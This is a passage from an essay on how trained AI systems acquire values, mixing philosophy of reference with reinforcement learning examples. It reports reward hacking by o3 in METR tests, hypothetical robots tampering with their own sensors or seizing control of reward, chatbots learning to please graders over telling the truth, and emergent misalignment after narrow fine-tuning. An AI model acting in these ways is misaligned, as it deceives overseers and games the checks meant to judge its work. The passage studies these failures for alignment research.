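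Newtonian physics held that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass, and that a body's mass doesn't depend on its speed, which is true only of rest mass. One of these claims is false whichever quantity Newton meant, and Field saw no good reason to say he meant one rather than the other. Field proposed that Newton's word "mass" partially referred to both. On this proposal, a sentence containing the word is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. For example, Newton's claim that it takes more force to give a body of greater mass the same acceleration is true, because it is true on both readings.

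Rabbits and rabbit parts always occur together, but the two masses can differ, and physicists can measure the difference. Like the woman who called two cats Smokey, Newton used one name for two things, and the measurements don't show which one he had in mind.

The robot's concept of Anna could have the same defect. Throughout training, her living body was in the same place as her memories and character. Suppose a later technology can preserve either without the other. Plan A keeps both, plan B keeps only the body, plan C keeps only the memories and character, and plan D keeps neither. On Field's approach, A is the best plan and D is the worst, but neither B nor C is better than the other. But a planner that gives every plan a single number will choose between B and C whenever their numbers differ. That choice will come from the weights that training happened to leave, not from anything the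 concept already determined.

### Carrying a value into a new model

Peter de Blanc gave this problem a mathematical form in "Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems" (2011). An ontological crisis occurs when an agent with goals defined in one model of the world replaces that model with a better one, in which the old terms no longer appear. In de Blanc's setting, a model is a finite set of states, together with the probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another. He looks for maps between the old states and the new ones under which actions have effects as similar as possible in the two models. A map may split a state, assigning it partly to one counterpart and partly to another. The value of a new state s′ is then the average value of its old counterparts:

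U_new(s′) = Σ ψ(s | s′) · U_old(s)

The sum runs over the old states s, and ψ(s | s′) is the share of s′ that the map assigns to s.

For instance, the robot's old model might have only two states for Anna, "well" with a value of 1 and "unwell" with a value of 0. Its new model distinguishes her health from her mood. If the map assigns the new state "healthy but miserable" 70% to "well" and 30% to "unwell", that state gets a value of 0.7. The method thus assigns a definite value to a case the old concept didn't settle. But the 70% comes from how the state responds to actions such as bringing coffee, so it would match how much misery matters only by coincidence.

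Several maps may also be equally good. Suppose the old model has two states, lamp on and lamp off, and the only action is pressing a switch that changes each into the other. The robot values the lamp being on. The new model has states X and Y, and the switch again changes each into the other. Matching "on" with either X or Y preserves the effects of the switch perfectly, but the robot would seek X under the first map and avoid it under the second. The robot could choose between the maps if it saw light in only one of the states, but not from the pattern of actions alone.

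The designers have to translate values from their model of the world into the robot's, much as de Blanc's agent has to translate its values from its own earlier model. John Wentworth (2020) called a general version of this the pointers problem, which is to say which variables in the world, or in an AI's model of it, correspond to the ones a person cares about. People often care about latent variables, which they infer but never observe directly, as the designers infer Anna's happiness from her face. Someone who pays to have her name engraved on a spacecraft leaving the solar system cares whether the name is really there, although she may never find out. There may be no corresponding variable if a person cares about, for example, the wishes of ghosts.

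The AI could avoid the translation by using the person's beliefs as well as her values. The model would then include everything she cares about, and the AI's plans would look good to her, but the AI would also act on her mistaken beliefs. This problem is smaller if she believes that better-informed sources deserve trust, since the AI would then trust them too.

An AI fluent in English may be able to explain what its designers mean by "happiness" without valuing happiness in that sense. If it can explain this, its world-model probably contains something close to the right concept, at least for ordinary cases. But rewarding it for convincing explanations could as easily lead it to value being convincing. Sharing a word also doesn't always settle which concept is meant, as with "mass".

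### Can an agent think its way through?

Byrnes calls this family of problems concept extrapolation. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* treats it as the main danger of limiting further changes to an AI's desires once it has good ones. He sees a concept as a fuzzy bundle of associations that shift as the learner finds out more. In a new situation, some associations may fit perfectly and others not at all. His example is an AI that values human flourishing, or deferring to people, and could talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of her faith.

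A person faced with such a case would think it over and keep checking how each possibility felt. Byrnes isn't sure what an AI would do. It might form a preference almost at random, dislike every option and do nothing, or drop the confused concept and build better ones. The new concepts would start with no value, as every concept did before the robot's first reward, so the AI would be indifferent to people even though it understood them better than before.

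Byrnes thinks people underestimate the problem because of how they test it. When asked whether some strange future counts as human flourishing, they consider whether it seems good to them. "Flourishing" partly means "good", so the concept appears to extend smoothly to every case. That smoothness comes from people's own moral reactions, and an AI that has the concept without those reactions may extend it in ways people would find blatantly wrong. In response to the objection that language models already judge science-fiction scenarios sensibly, Byrnes says that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so these scenarios are not really new to the models in the way that the modern world would be new to an ancient Egyptian.

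One hope is to find a concept so precise that no discovery could split it. Byrnes doesn't think this is obviously doomed, but he knows of no concept that is precise enough, safe for a powerful AI to pursue single-mindedly, and useful for protecting society against other AIs. Such a concept would also have to stay precise in every future the AI could bring about. Mass seemed as precise as almost any concept in 1700, and later discoveries still split it.

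A commenter on Byrnes's essay disputes the contrast with people. The commenter suggests that language models such as Claude Opus already reason about moderately unfamiliar cases from moral intuitions, which they got from human writing and training on a written set of principles. The commenter also argues that much of human morality comes from culture and argument rather than instinct. For most of history, people lived alongside slaves and saw nothing wrong with it. Concern for distant strangers spread through reasoning, and some people now feel it viscerally because they have lived with the idea long enough.

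This is a good reply to the claim that only a creature with human instincts could extend a moral concept sensibly. Byrnes concedes that he expects blatant failures on the basis of an impression, without a crisp argument. But the history of slavery also shows how long people can reason from shared instincts and still get an important case wrong. An AI would begin its reflection from whatever its training had led it to value. If the household robot values only Anna, it can think about the stranger at length and still find no reason to value him, because it correctly concludes that he isn't Anna.

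## The person, the smile or the sensor: which link in the causal chain

The robot's reward depends on a causal chain: Anna is pleased, she smiles, light from her smile reaches the camera, the detector fires, and a 1 is recorded in the robot's memory. As long as each link leads to the next, the robot could come to value any of them.

Anna and her undetached parts always occur together, but one link in this causal chain can occur without another, and the robot's plans then depend on which link it values. Suppose Anna has a stomach ache and doesn't want coffee. A robot that values her being pleased would fetch a hot-water bottle, while one that values smiles might tell her jokes until she smiled. If it valued the light pattern, it could hold a photograph of a smile in front of its camera. If it valued the firing of the detector, it could connect a battery to the circuit. A robot that valued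 the record would only need to write a 1 into its memory.

### Flies and small dark things

The standard philosophical example is a frog that darts out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving. In its pond, most such things are flies. When the frog swallows a lead pellet that somebody has rolled past, it makes a mistake if the state in its brain means "fly". If the state means "small, dark, moving thing", the frog was right about the pellet, even though it got no food.

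On the simplest theory, a mental state represents whatever causes it. Jerry Fodor objected that this leaves no room for mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates his objection with crumpled paper that blows down a street and makes somebody think of a cat. Since paper caused the thought, the theory implies that the person's concept means "cat or crumpled paper" and that the person was right. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because a disjunction is a statement with "or" in it. The chapter *Covariance II* adds that some cats never cause the thought. The poster activates the robot's concept of a smile, and Anna's smile doesn't while she has her back to the camera, so the robot's concept has both problems.

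The distality problem is to explain why a thought is about one link in the causal chain that produces it and not another. Someone who sees a chair across the room represents the chair, not the light coming from it or the activity in their own retinas. Otherwise they wouldn't walk over and sit on it. But the light and the retinal activity carry information about the chair, and they are closer causes of the thought than the chair is.

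Choosing between "fly" and "small, dark, moving thing" is a different problem, because both describe the same object at the same point in the causal chain. For the robot, "happy face" and "upturned mouth" also describe a single link, whereas Anna's face and the light on the lens are different links.

### Dretske's recruited indicators

Fred Dretske argues in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that reward determines what a learner's internal state represents. Suppose a rat gets food for pressing a bar, but only when a light is on. Some state inside the rat occurs when the light is on, and at first it has no particular effect. The food strengthens a connection from this state to the pressing movement. The state comes to control the movement because it indicates the light. From then on, Dretske says, the state has the function of indicating the light, and if it later occurs in the dark, it misrepresents.

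*Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (Ludwig, 1993) also describes Dretske's account of desire. If the connection forms because the movement results in some stimulus R, the tendency to form such connections is a desire for R. In the robot, R seems to be the firing of the detector, because the firing strengthens the connection whether or not Anna is there. So on Dretske's theory the robot might have a concept of Anna and a desire for the detector to fire.

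It's less clear that his theory gives the robot a concept of Anna. Strictly, a state indicates something only if that thing is certain to be the case whenever the state occurs, given suitable background conditions. During the hundred rewards, every link in the chain met this standard.

Dretske had noticed the difficulty in 1986, in the case of marine bacteria that can't tolerate oxygen. They carry tiny magnets that align with the Earth's magnetic field and direct them down into mud that is almost free of oxygen. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. If the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, the bacteria have made a mistake, but if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they haven't. Selection favoured magnets that indicated the mud by indicating the field, so it doesn't seem to favour either description.

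Dretske's answer at the time was to require a creature that can keep learning new ways to detect the same distant thing. A robot might learn to recognise Anna by her face, then by her voice, her footsteps and her coat on the hook. No fixed list of nearby signals would then cover everything its concept responds to, and Anna is what the signals have in common. But Barry Loewer pointed out that learning ends at death, and by then the list is complete. The robot's hundred rewards make an even shorter list. Dretske could appeal to signals the robot might have learned later, but which signals it would connect to the concept depends on what the concept already is.

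Buckner (2022) presents a dilemma for Dretske in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*. If indication has to be perfect, a learner can hardly ever misrepresent anything during training, although real learners make mistakes all the time. If it can be imperfect, a bird's hunting signal indicates houseflies, flies, prey and small dark specks, each to some degree, and reinforcement depends only on how well each one correlates with reward. The robot's case is harder than the bird's because all its correlations were perfect.

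Ludwig makes the related objection that reinforcement depends only on the near end of the chain. A stimulus has the same reinforcing effect whatever distant state of affairs lies behind it. This is literally true of the robot, since the designers built the circuit to respond to camera input, and it gives the same reward for a photograph as for Anna.

### Millikan's and Neander's rival answers

Ruth Millikan focuses more on the system that uses a representation than on what causes it. The frog's prey-catching system uses the visual signal, and it survived in frogs because, on enough occasions, there was food where the frog snapped. The signal therefore means "frog food". This seems to solve the distality problem, because frogs were fed by the food and not by their retinal images. But a frog can't catch a fly unless light from the fly reaches its eyes, so it is not obvious that the theory rules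 out the nearer links.

The robot's planner is the system that uses its concepts. A plan earned the reward that reinforced it only if the detector fired. Anna didn't have to be pleased, since a polite smile would have been enough. If reward is the kind of selection that matters, Millikan's theory implies that the concept refers to the detector firing. But perhaps the designers tried several robots and kept this one because the residents were happier with it. If that selection is what matters, the theory implies that the concept refers to Anna's happiness.

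Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu suggests that the designers shouldn't take much comfort from this. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. They enjoy it, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at something red, such as the rising sun. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the brain state means "no snorf here". Pietroski objects that if somebody planted a red flag among the snorf, the kimu would eagerly approach it.

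Millikan accepts the consequence. She replies that animals can represent properties that never cause their perceptions, as a tortoise might represent something as food although its nutritional value is invisible. She may be right about tortoises, but designers who want to predict the robot's next plan need to know what it will go towards, and they can't learn that from the reason they kept it.

For Karen Neander, what a representation means depends on what selection shaped the system that produces it to respond to. A frog's visual system can't detect nourishment, so selection can't have favoured responding to it. On her view, the frog's signal therefore means something like "small, dark, moving thing". A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts this reading with "this is food", the content a theorist like Millikan would assign.

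Neander has a separate rule for deciding which link in the causal chain a representation is about. The frog responds to light as a means of responding to the small dark thing, but not the other way round, so the content is the small dark thing. On her theory, the robot's visual concept would probably be about a mouth of a certain shape, with the light and the camera signal only as means. It could be about Anna's pleasure if learning had favoured the visual system for tracking pleasure. Training a world-model to predict what the camera will see next might favour this, because a pleased person behaves differently from a polite one. But Neander's theory covers only perceptual representations, and the robot also plans with other kinds.

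According to *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, the consensus is that none of the earlier attempts to choose between such contents is convincing. Artiga and Sebastián argue in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation* that newer theories based on information also face the problem of distance.

### One encounter, two corrections

Buckner's own proposal is that a representation is about whatever the learner's error corrections tend to bring it into better contact with over time. Suppose the robot mistakes the poster for Anna and predicts that she will turn her head. When the poster doesn't move, the robot's world-model adjusts so that posters no longer activate its concept of Anna. If such corrections keep bringing the concept into better contact with Anna, it is about Anna, even though the robot once applied it to a poster.

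The value function learns from the reward instead, which was 1 because the detector fired at the poster. The encounter can therefore make the robot better at telling the poster from Anna while also raising the score it gives posters.

So solving the distality problem would not solve the designers' problem. Even if the robot has one concept that clearly refers to Anna and another that clearly refers to the detector, which one it values depends on which one predicts the reward.

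### More data and the sensor

After the hundred identical smiles, the delta rule had given the features "Anna", "human", "smile" and "detector" a weight of 0.25 each. Anna then frowns in front of the robot, which predicts a reward of 0.5 and receives 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights of "Anna" and "human" fall by 0.05 each, to 0.20. At her next smile, the robot predicts 0.90 and receives 1, so all four weights rise by 0.01. As frowns and smiles alternate, weight shifts from "Anna" and "human" to "smile" and "detector", until the first two have a weight of 0 and the last two have 0.5 each. This is the minimum-norm solution, the set of weights closest to zero that fits the history.

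Then, when nobody is home, sunlight reflected from a spoon sets off the detector. The robot predicts a reward of 0.5 and receives 1, so the weight of "detector" rises to 0.55. At Anna's next smile it predicts 1.05, which is slightly too high, so all four weights fall by 0.005. If all three situations keep recurring, the weights end up at (0, 0, 0, 1).

| Reward history | Anna | Human | Smile | Detector |
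|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna smiling, reward 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Also Anna frowning, reward 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Also a reflection fires the detector, reward 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The spoon example generalizes. Because the detector's firing determines the reward, a weight of 1 on "detector" and 0 on everything else predicts every reward correctly in any history the robot could have. Every other candidate fails as soon as the robot meets a situation where that candidate differs from the detector. Varied data can therefore settle which link the robot values, but only in favour of the sensor.

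A fifth feature for whether Anna is pleased, which is what the designers cared about, would do no better. Polite smiles earn a full reward even when she isn't pleased, and that alone would bring the feature's weight down to zero.

A better detector doesn't change this. Even if the circuit never mistakes a spoon for a smile, the robot gets no reward when Anna smiles with her back to the camera. If we add that situation to the smiles and frowns, the weights are again (0, 0, 0, 1).

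Hibbard and Yudkowsky's old exchange about smile recognisers left out the possibility that a learner would value the recogniser's output, which could happen even if nothing could fool the recogniser. Hibbard later moved away from rewards of this kind. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012), he proposed defining an AI's goals over its learned model of the environment, so that it would gain nothing by deceiving its own sensors. That addresses the sensor problem, but somebody still has to find the part of the model that represents human happiness.

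The calculation assumes that the robot has a concept of its detector. If it has none, "smile" takes all the weight after the frowns. If one smile in ten then happens out of view, that weight averages about 0.9, and the robot's predictions are always slightly wrong. A concept such as "smiling face turned towards me" would remove the error, and it would gain value once the world-model contained it. This concept is closer to the sensor than "smile" is, so the value can move down the chain even in a robot that knows nothing about its own wiring.

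The causal chain continues past the detector to the record of reward in memory. If a technician disconnects the circuit and enters a few rewards by hand, the detector no longer fits the history of rewards, but the record does. A robot with a concept of that record could come to value reward itself.

Byrnes's *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* distinguishes two ways training can go wrong. In specification gaming, the reward function rewards something the designers didn't want. In goal misgeneralisation, the value function differs from the reward function. By these definitions, a robot that ends up at (0, 0, 0, 1) has learned its reward perfectly, and the fault is in the reward. A robot that still values Anna after the afternoon with the spoon has misgeneralised, even though its designers wanted it to value her.

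Byrnes is criticising a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, to reward AI agents with measured quantities chosen to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Byrnes replies that an AI could get more reward by taking the step tracker off the user and attaching it to a paint shaker. Silver and Sutton would also let users report how satisfied they are, and use the reports to correct the reward. This would presumably correct for the paint shaker, but it also adds a new link near the end of the causal chain. The user's report may not match their actual satisfaction, just as a smile may not reflect pleasure.

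### A learner that tests the chain on purpose

The robot needed an accident to separate its detector's output from a smile, but a more capable learner could arrange the test itself. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne (2022) imagine a box with a screen displaying a number for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. In what they call the distal model, the reward is the number on the screen. In the proximal model, it is the number the camera sees. The two models predict the same reward until something comes between the screen and the camera, so the agent can find out which is right by writing a high number on a piece of paper and holding it in front of the camera.

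Suppose the robot plans to get as much reward as it can, and coffee earns it a reward 80% of the time. If the proximal model is right, a photograph taped over the lens would earn a reward every time. Trying the photograph once loses the robot 0.8 of a reward on average if the distal model is right, but if the proximal model is right, the robot gains an average of 0.2 per attempt from then on, or about 200 over the next thousand attempts. The test is therefore worth making if the robot gives the proximal model a probability above about 0.4%.

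Cohen and his co-authors assume that the agent generates hypotheses at least as well as a person, plans rationally under uncertainty and loses little by testing. They also assume that it has no large inductive bias against the proximal model. For the robot, a large bias would mean giving that model a starting probability below 0.4%. They conclude that the agent would probably take control of its reward and protect that control from people, with catastrophic results. This conclusion also assumes that an agent with enough options has some way to intervene, and that a sufficiently advanced agent would defeat the people who try to stop it.

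Their agent already wants reward and is only unsure what produces it. Alex Turner argues in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that training with reward need not produce such an agent. Reward changes the learner by strengthening whatever thoughts led to it, but the learner needn't want it. Suppose the robot values only Anna when it works out that taping a photograph over the lens would fire the detector. This plan does nothing for Anna, so the robot's value function gives it a low score. The robot doesn't carry it out, so no reward arrives to change the value function. The robot knows that the photograph would bring reward, but that knowledge stays in its world-model and doesn't affect what it values.

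Turner's argument is good for a robot that gives the detector no value, but weaker for a blend. The robot with four weights of 0.25 scores Anna's smile at 1 and the detector firing alone at 0.25, so it has no reason to touch the circuit while she is around. But when she goes on holiday, an empty kitchen scores 0, and setting off the detector is the best plan available. The robot does so, receives a reward of 1 instead of the 0.25 it predicted, and gives the detector more weight. Random exploration during training, or another sunny afternoon, could have the same effect on a robot that would never have chosen to set off the detector. A learner keeps a distant value only if it avoids such situations or if something limits how much they can change its value function.

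### Graders as the last link

When people grade an AI's answers, the last links in the causal chain before the reward are in the grader's mind. Suppose a company trains a chatbot this way, hoping it will come to value honesty. An honest answer matches what the chatbot's world-model represents as true. But the world-model also represents what the user believes, since it needs this to predict the user's replies. The value function can therefore compare the answer with the truth or with the user's beliefs, and neither comparison is obviously harder to learn.

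Comparing an answer with the truth usually gives the same result as comparing it with the user's belief, and the linear model gives each comparison a weight of 0.5. If the chatbot then gets no reward for a true answer that the user thinks is false, the only weights that fit are 0 for truth and 1 for the user's belief. A false answer that the user believes has the same effect, because it still earns a reward. Friedl and colleagues reached the same conclusion about fallible evaluators without assuming a linear model.

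The example assumes a value function that starts from nothing. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before any training with reward, and they inherit much of how people reason and a good deal of ordinary decency. It is uncertain how much of this would survive far more training with reward.

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, gave OpenAI's reasoning model o3 programming and research tasks, each with code that scored the result. In one task, the model had to write a faster version of a program. Instead, it wrote code that searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned that answer, and interfered with the timing. METR found cheating of this sort in about 30% of o3's runs on one set of tasks, RE-Bench, and in 0.7% of its runs on another, HCAST. Its researchers thought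 the difference arose because the model could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench. That fits the idea that a learner must have a concept of the last link in the causal chain before it can aim at it.

The results don't show that o3 valued a high score. METR observed only its behaviour, and training may have left it with habits of getting past tests. But the model wasn't confused about the task. When the researchers asked whether the user had intended such cheating, it answered no all ten times.

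## This person or people in general: how widely value spreads

Even if the robot has come to value people, rather than smiles or its sensor, it could value some people and not others. Suppose Anna has three family members, all abroad until training ends. The hundred rewards fit the nested concepts "Anna", "Anna's family" and "humans" equally well, so the robot could have learned to value any of the three. It might or might not bring coffee to Anna's brother when he comes home, or to the plumber.

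The plumber never visited during training, so the robot has to extrapolate from one person. A few smiles from him would have ruled out both narrower concepts.

### Naming by pointing

According to causal theories of reference, a word gets its reference from an occasion when somebody applied it to a sample. A naturalist points at a spiny animal and calls it an echidna, and other people pick up the word from her. Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny noticed that the animal is also a monotreme (a mammal that lays eggs), a mammal and a vertebrate, so the naturalist pointed at a sample of all four kinds. She must therefore have applied the word to the animal *as* an echidna. According to Jutronić's *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, Sterelny coined the name "qua problem" in 1983 ("qua" is Latin for "as"). Pointing doesn't limit the candidates to natural kinds either, since a horse can also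 be a pet.

Unlike Quine's rabbits and rabbit parts, which always appear together, these candidates apply to different sets of animals. If the naturalist says that a mouse isn't an echidna, she rules out "mammal" and "vertebrate". But if she only ever points at echidnas, all four candidates remain possible, however often she does it.

Devitt and Sterelny's solution was that the person who gives the name needs some idea of what she is naming, for example that it is a whole animal and not its spines. But this idea contains concepts too, and something has to fix what they refer to. The robot has a more basic difficulty, because its reward comes with no such idea. If anything takes the place of the namer's idea, it has to be in the robot.

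Devitt also held that speakers ground a name in its bearer many times, not only when they first give it. The entry *historical causal theories* in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this as a way to explain how a name's reference can change even though the original naming can't. Rewards are a bit like these groundings. A hundred rewards in Anna's kitchen ground the value in Anna, her family and humans in general alike, and a run of rewards from the plumber would shift it towards humans in general.

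### Three Dalmatians

People learning words cope surprisingly well with nested concepts. In an experiment in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (Xu and Tenenbaum, 2007), 22 students helped a puppet, Mr Frog, whose language has words such as "fep". They saw either one or three photographs of feps, then picked out the other feps from 24 pictures. If the examples were Dalmatians, the pictures were two more Dalmatians, two other dogs, four other animals, and sixteen vegetables and vehicles. Other trials used peppers and trucks in the same way.

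After seeing one example, the students chose 96% of the closest matches (other Dalmatians), 76% of the next closest (other dogs) and 9% of the remaining animals, averaged over the three sorts of object. After seeing three Dalmatians, they chose only 16% of the other dogs, although nothing had ruled those out. After seeing three dogs of different breeds, they chose 91% of the other dogs. After seeing three different animals, they chose 87% of the remaining animals. Xu and Tenenbaum also tested three- and four-year-olds with toys, and report that the children, like the students, extended a word to all dogs more readily after seeing several breeds.

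Their explanation uses a rule that Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths had applied to generalisation in general, the size principle. If "fep" meant any dog, and the three examples were a random sample of feps, it would be an odd coincidence that all three were Dalmatians. A concept that covers fewer things makes the same examples more probable:

p(examples | concept) = (1 / size)ⁿ

Here n is the number of examples, and the formula applies to concepts that include all of them. By Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies this probability by the concept's prior, which is how plausible the concept was before any examples, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

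The result depends heavily on the prior. With equal priors for every possible set of objects, the best concept would always be the set of examples already seen, and the learner would never extend a word to anything new. If the robot counted meetings instead of people, both "Anna on those hundred occasions" and "Anna until training ends", a relative of Goodman's grue, would score higher than "Anna". Xu and Tenenbaum avoid this by considering only concepts in a tree of natural categories, which they built from people's judgments of similarity.

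### Where the examples come from

Suppose the robot could meet only the 100 people of one village. "Anna" then has size 1, "Anna's family" has size 4 and "humans" has size 100, and all three have equal priors. If each rewarded meeting is a random draw from the valued concept, the probability that the first is with Anna is 1, 1/4 or 1/100 under the three concepts. Dividing each probability by their sum, 1.26, gives "Anna" 79%, "Anna's family" 20% and "humans" 0.8%. After three meetings, all with Anna, the probabilities are 1, 1/64 and one in a million, so "Anna" reaches 98.5%.

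But if meetings happen for reasons unrelated to the concept, Anna's presence is equally probable whichever concept is right. The evidence can only rule out concepts that don't include her, so each of the three concepts keeps its probability of one third, however many meetings there are.

The robot can turn these figures into a prediction about a new person by adding up the probabilities of every concept that includes them.

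| Next person to smile | Draws from the concept, 1 meeting | Draws from the concept, 3 meetings | Unrelated meetings, any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Her brother | 21% | 1.5% | 67% |
| The plumber | 0.8% | 0.0001% | 33% |

The delta rule gives the numbers in the last column. With three equally strong features and all weights starting at zero, "Anna", "family" and "human" each end up with a weight of 1/3. The brother has two of these features and scores 2/3, while the plumber has one and scores 1/3. More smiles from Anna don't change these scores. Xu and Tenenbaum criticize associative models of word learning on similar grounds. When a learner hears three Dalmatians called "fep", the word correlates perfectly with the features of both Dalmatians and dogs, so the correlation gives no reason to prefer the narrower meaning.

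For the robot, that indifference is mostly right. Anna was in the kitchen because she lives there and the others were abroad. Nobody sampled her from the set of people whose smiles earn a reward, and the circuit only marked situations after they arose. A robot that reasoned like the students would become almost certain that only Anna's smile earned a reward, and it would be wrong, because the plumber's smile earns just as much.

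The robot's own choices don't change this. Once it values Anna a little more than other people, it may look for her more often, and most of its later rewards will then come from her. Those rewards reflect its habit of seeking her out, and the robot can't use them to work out whether seeing the plumber would also have been rewarded, because it never went to see him.

If the designers had deliberately picked Anna out of the village to show the robot whom to serve, her repeated appearance would be evidence that they meant her. Even a suspicion of this would have a large effect. If the robot thinks that one meeting in ten is drawn from the concept and the other nine from the whole village, then after three meetings with Anna it gives "Anna" a probability of 97%. But the robot does this reasoning about the designers in its world-model. It could conclude that they want it to serve only Anna while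 its value function, still following the delta rule, gives the plumber a third of Anna's score.

Theories of human learning also disagree about such cases. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, point out that the leading models of how people categorise things differ qualitatively from the leading models of how they generalise. So the students' behaviour with Mr Frog's words is weak evidence about what people do when a reward doesn't come from a teacher.

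### Ducklings and geese

In some animals, how widely value spreads is innate. In filial imprinting, which *Visual Imprinting in Birds* reviews, a newly hatched chick or duckling follows a conspicuous object, usually its mother in nature, learns what the object looks like and then restricts its social preferences to it. *Here I am, why don’t you answer me?* describes the result as a preference for the familiar individual over unfamiliar ones. The chick also has to recognise that individual from all sides. *Statistical learning in domestic chicks is modulated by strain and sex* suggests that chicks link different views of the hen because they see them in close succession.

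Sexual imprinting, which shapes whom a bird courts as an adult, has to extend beyond the individual the bird imprinted on, because that individual is often its mother, who is not normally a potential mate. *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch* describes a mallard drake raised by greylag geese alongside mallard siblings. As an adult he flocks with mallards but courts greylags. He learned what a mate looks like from his foster mother and generalized it to her whole species.

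Experience of one animal can therefore give a young bird both an attachment to that individual and a preference for its species. The bird's experience determines which goose it follows and which species it courts, while its learning system determines whether each preference covers an individual or a species. Imprinting is only an analogy for the robot, however, because it works by exposure, without external reward, and its two forms take effect at different ages. It also isn't clear that a chick has the concept of an individual. A very detailed memory of one hen's appearance would produce the same preference, and would apply equally to another hen that looked identical.

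### Which feature gets attention

Humans are more flexible than ducklings, partly because attention affects what they learn from a reward. Yael Niv and colleagues studied this in 2015 using pictures that differed in colour, shape and pattern, only one of which affected the chance of a reward. A person who attends to colour learns mostly about colour. According to the review *Advanced Reinforcement Learning and Its Connections with Brain Neuroscience*, attention biases both the value people calculate when they choose and the update they make afterwards, and the outcomes redirect attention.

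These two effects can leave a learner with quite different values. *Abstract rule learning promotes cognitive flexibility in complex environments across species* compares models of rats' learning in which attention acts during choice, during learning, or during both. Suppose the robot puts 80% of its attention on who is in the kitchen ("Anna") and 20% on what sort of thing is there ("human").

If attention acts only during learning, it scales the corrections, and the weights end up at 0.8 for "Anna" and 0.2 for "human". The plumber scores 0.2, even if the robot later attends more to "human". If attention acts only at choice, both features receive the same corrections and both weights rise to 1. Anna then scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, and the plumber scores 0.2 as before. But if the robot's attention later shifts to 80% on "human", his score rises to 0.8 without any new reward. The model in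 *A hierarchical reinforcement learning model explains individual differences in attentional set shifting* also multiplies each feature's weight by the attention to its dimension when calculating a stimulus's value.

If attention acts at both points, the attended feature's advantage compounds. The weights end up at about 1.18 and 0.29, and the plumber scores only 0.06. Byrnes's rule that credit goes to the active thought would have a similar effect on a robot that thought of Anna only as Anna. So the designers can't tell from the rewards alone how much the robot will care about a plumber, or predict from how it treats him now how much it will care next month.

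### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished language model further on a smaller set of examples, has produced striking evidence about narrow and wide concepts in trained networks. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers that contained insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get money quickly and argued for the eradication of humans, all in reply to prompts unrelated to programming. This is called emergent misalignment. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with new sets of narrowly harmful examples. Their paper, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, notes that experts surveyed before the first results came out had not expected it.

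The examples fit both the concept "write insecure code" and the wider concept "do harm". A learner that followed the size principle would have grown surer of the narrower concept with each example. GPT-4o seems to have learned something closer to the wider one. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the training data presented the insecure code as educational. This would make sense if GPT-4o had learned the wider concept, because insecure code written for a lesson does not fit "do harm".

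Anna Soligo and colleagues then compared how easily a model learns the narrow and the general solution. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that Soligo's team found the general solution much easier to learn, as measured by efficiency and stability. Hao and Andrews (2026) report in *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* that the general solution consistently reached a lower loss, or training error, even on the narrow task.

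Zhang and colleagues also looked for a narrower solution, a run that learned the training data at least as well as another but behaved better on other questions. They repeatedly fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, raising and lowering the size of the training steps in a different pattern each time. The more questions they asked, the smaller such differences between runs became. They tested only one model and one set of advice, so a narrow solution may still exist, but it is unlikely to turn up by chance.

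### How far the effect reaches

The wide concept doesn't apply equally everywhere. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far 822 prompts that people had sent to chatbots were from the training examples in the model's internal representation. They did this before any harmful fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and training data, where −1 would mean that harmfulness always fell as distance rose. This probably overstates how well distance predicts the harmfulness of a single answer, because the researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of each network with the strongest correlation.

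They also rewrote training examples in another format while keeping the content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into code. This cut the misalignment by 52.5% on average. If the models had simply acquired the concept "do harm", the format should have mattered much less. The pattern looks more like the students' choices after seeing a single Dalmatian, when they picked most dogs and a few other animals.

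The model matters as well as the data. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on the same 13 datasets with the same procedure, and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. For each kind, they measured how much of the available room for misbehaviour the fine-tuning had used up:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

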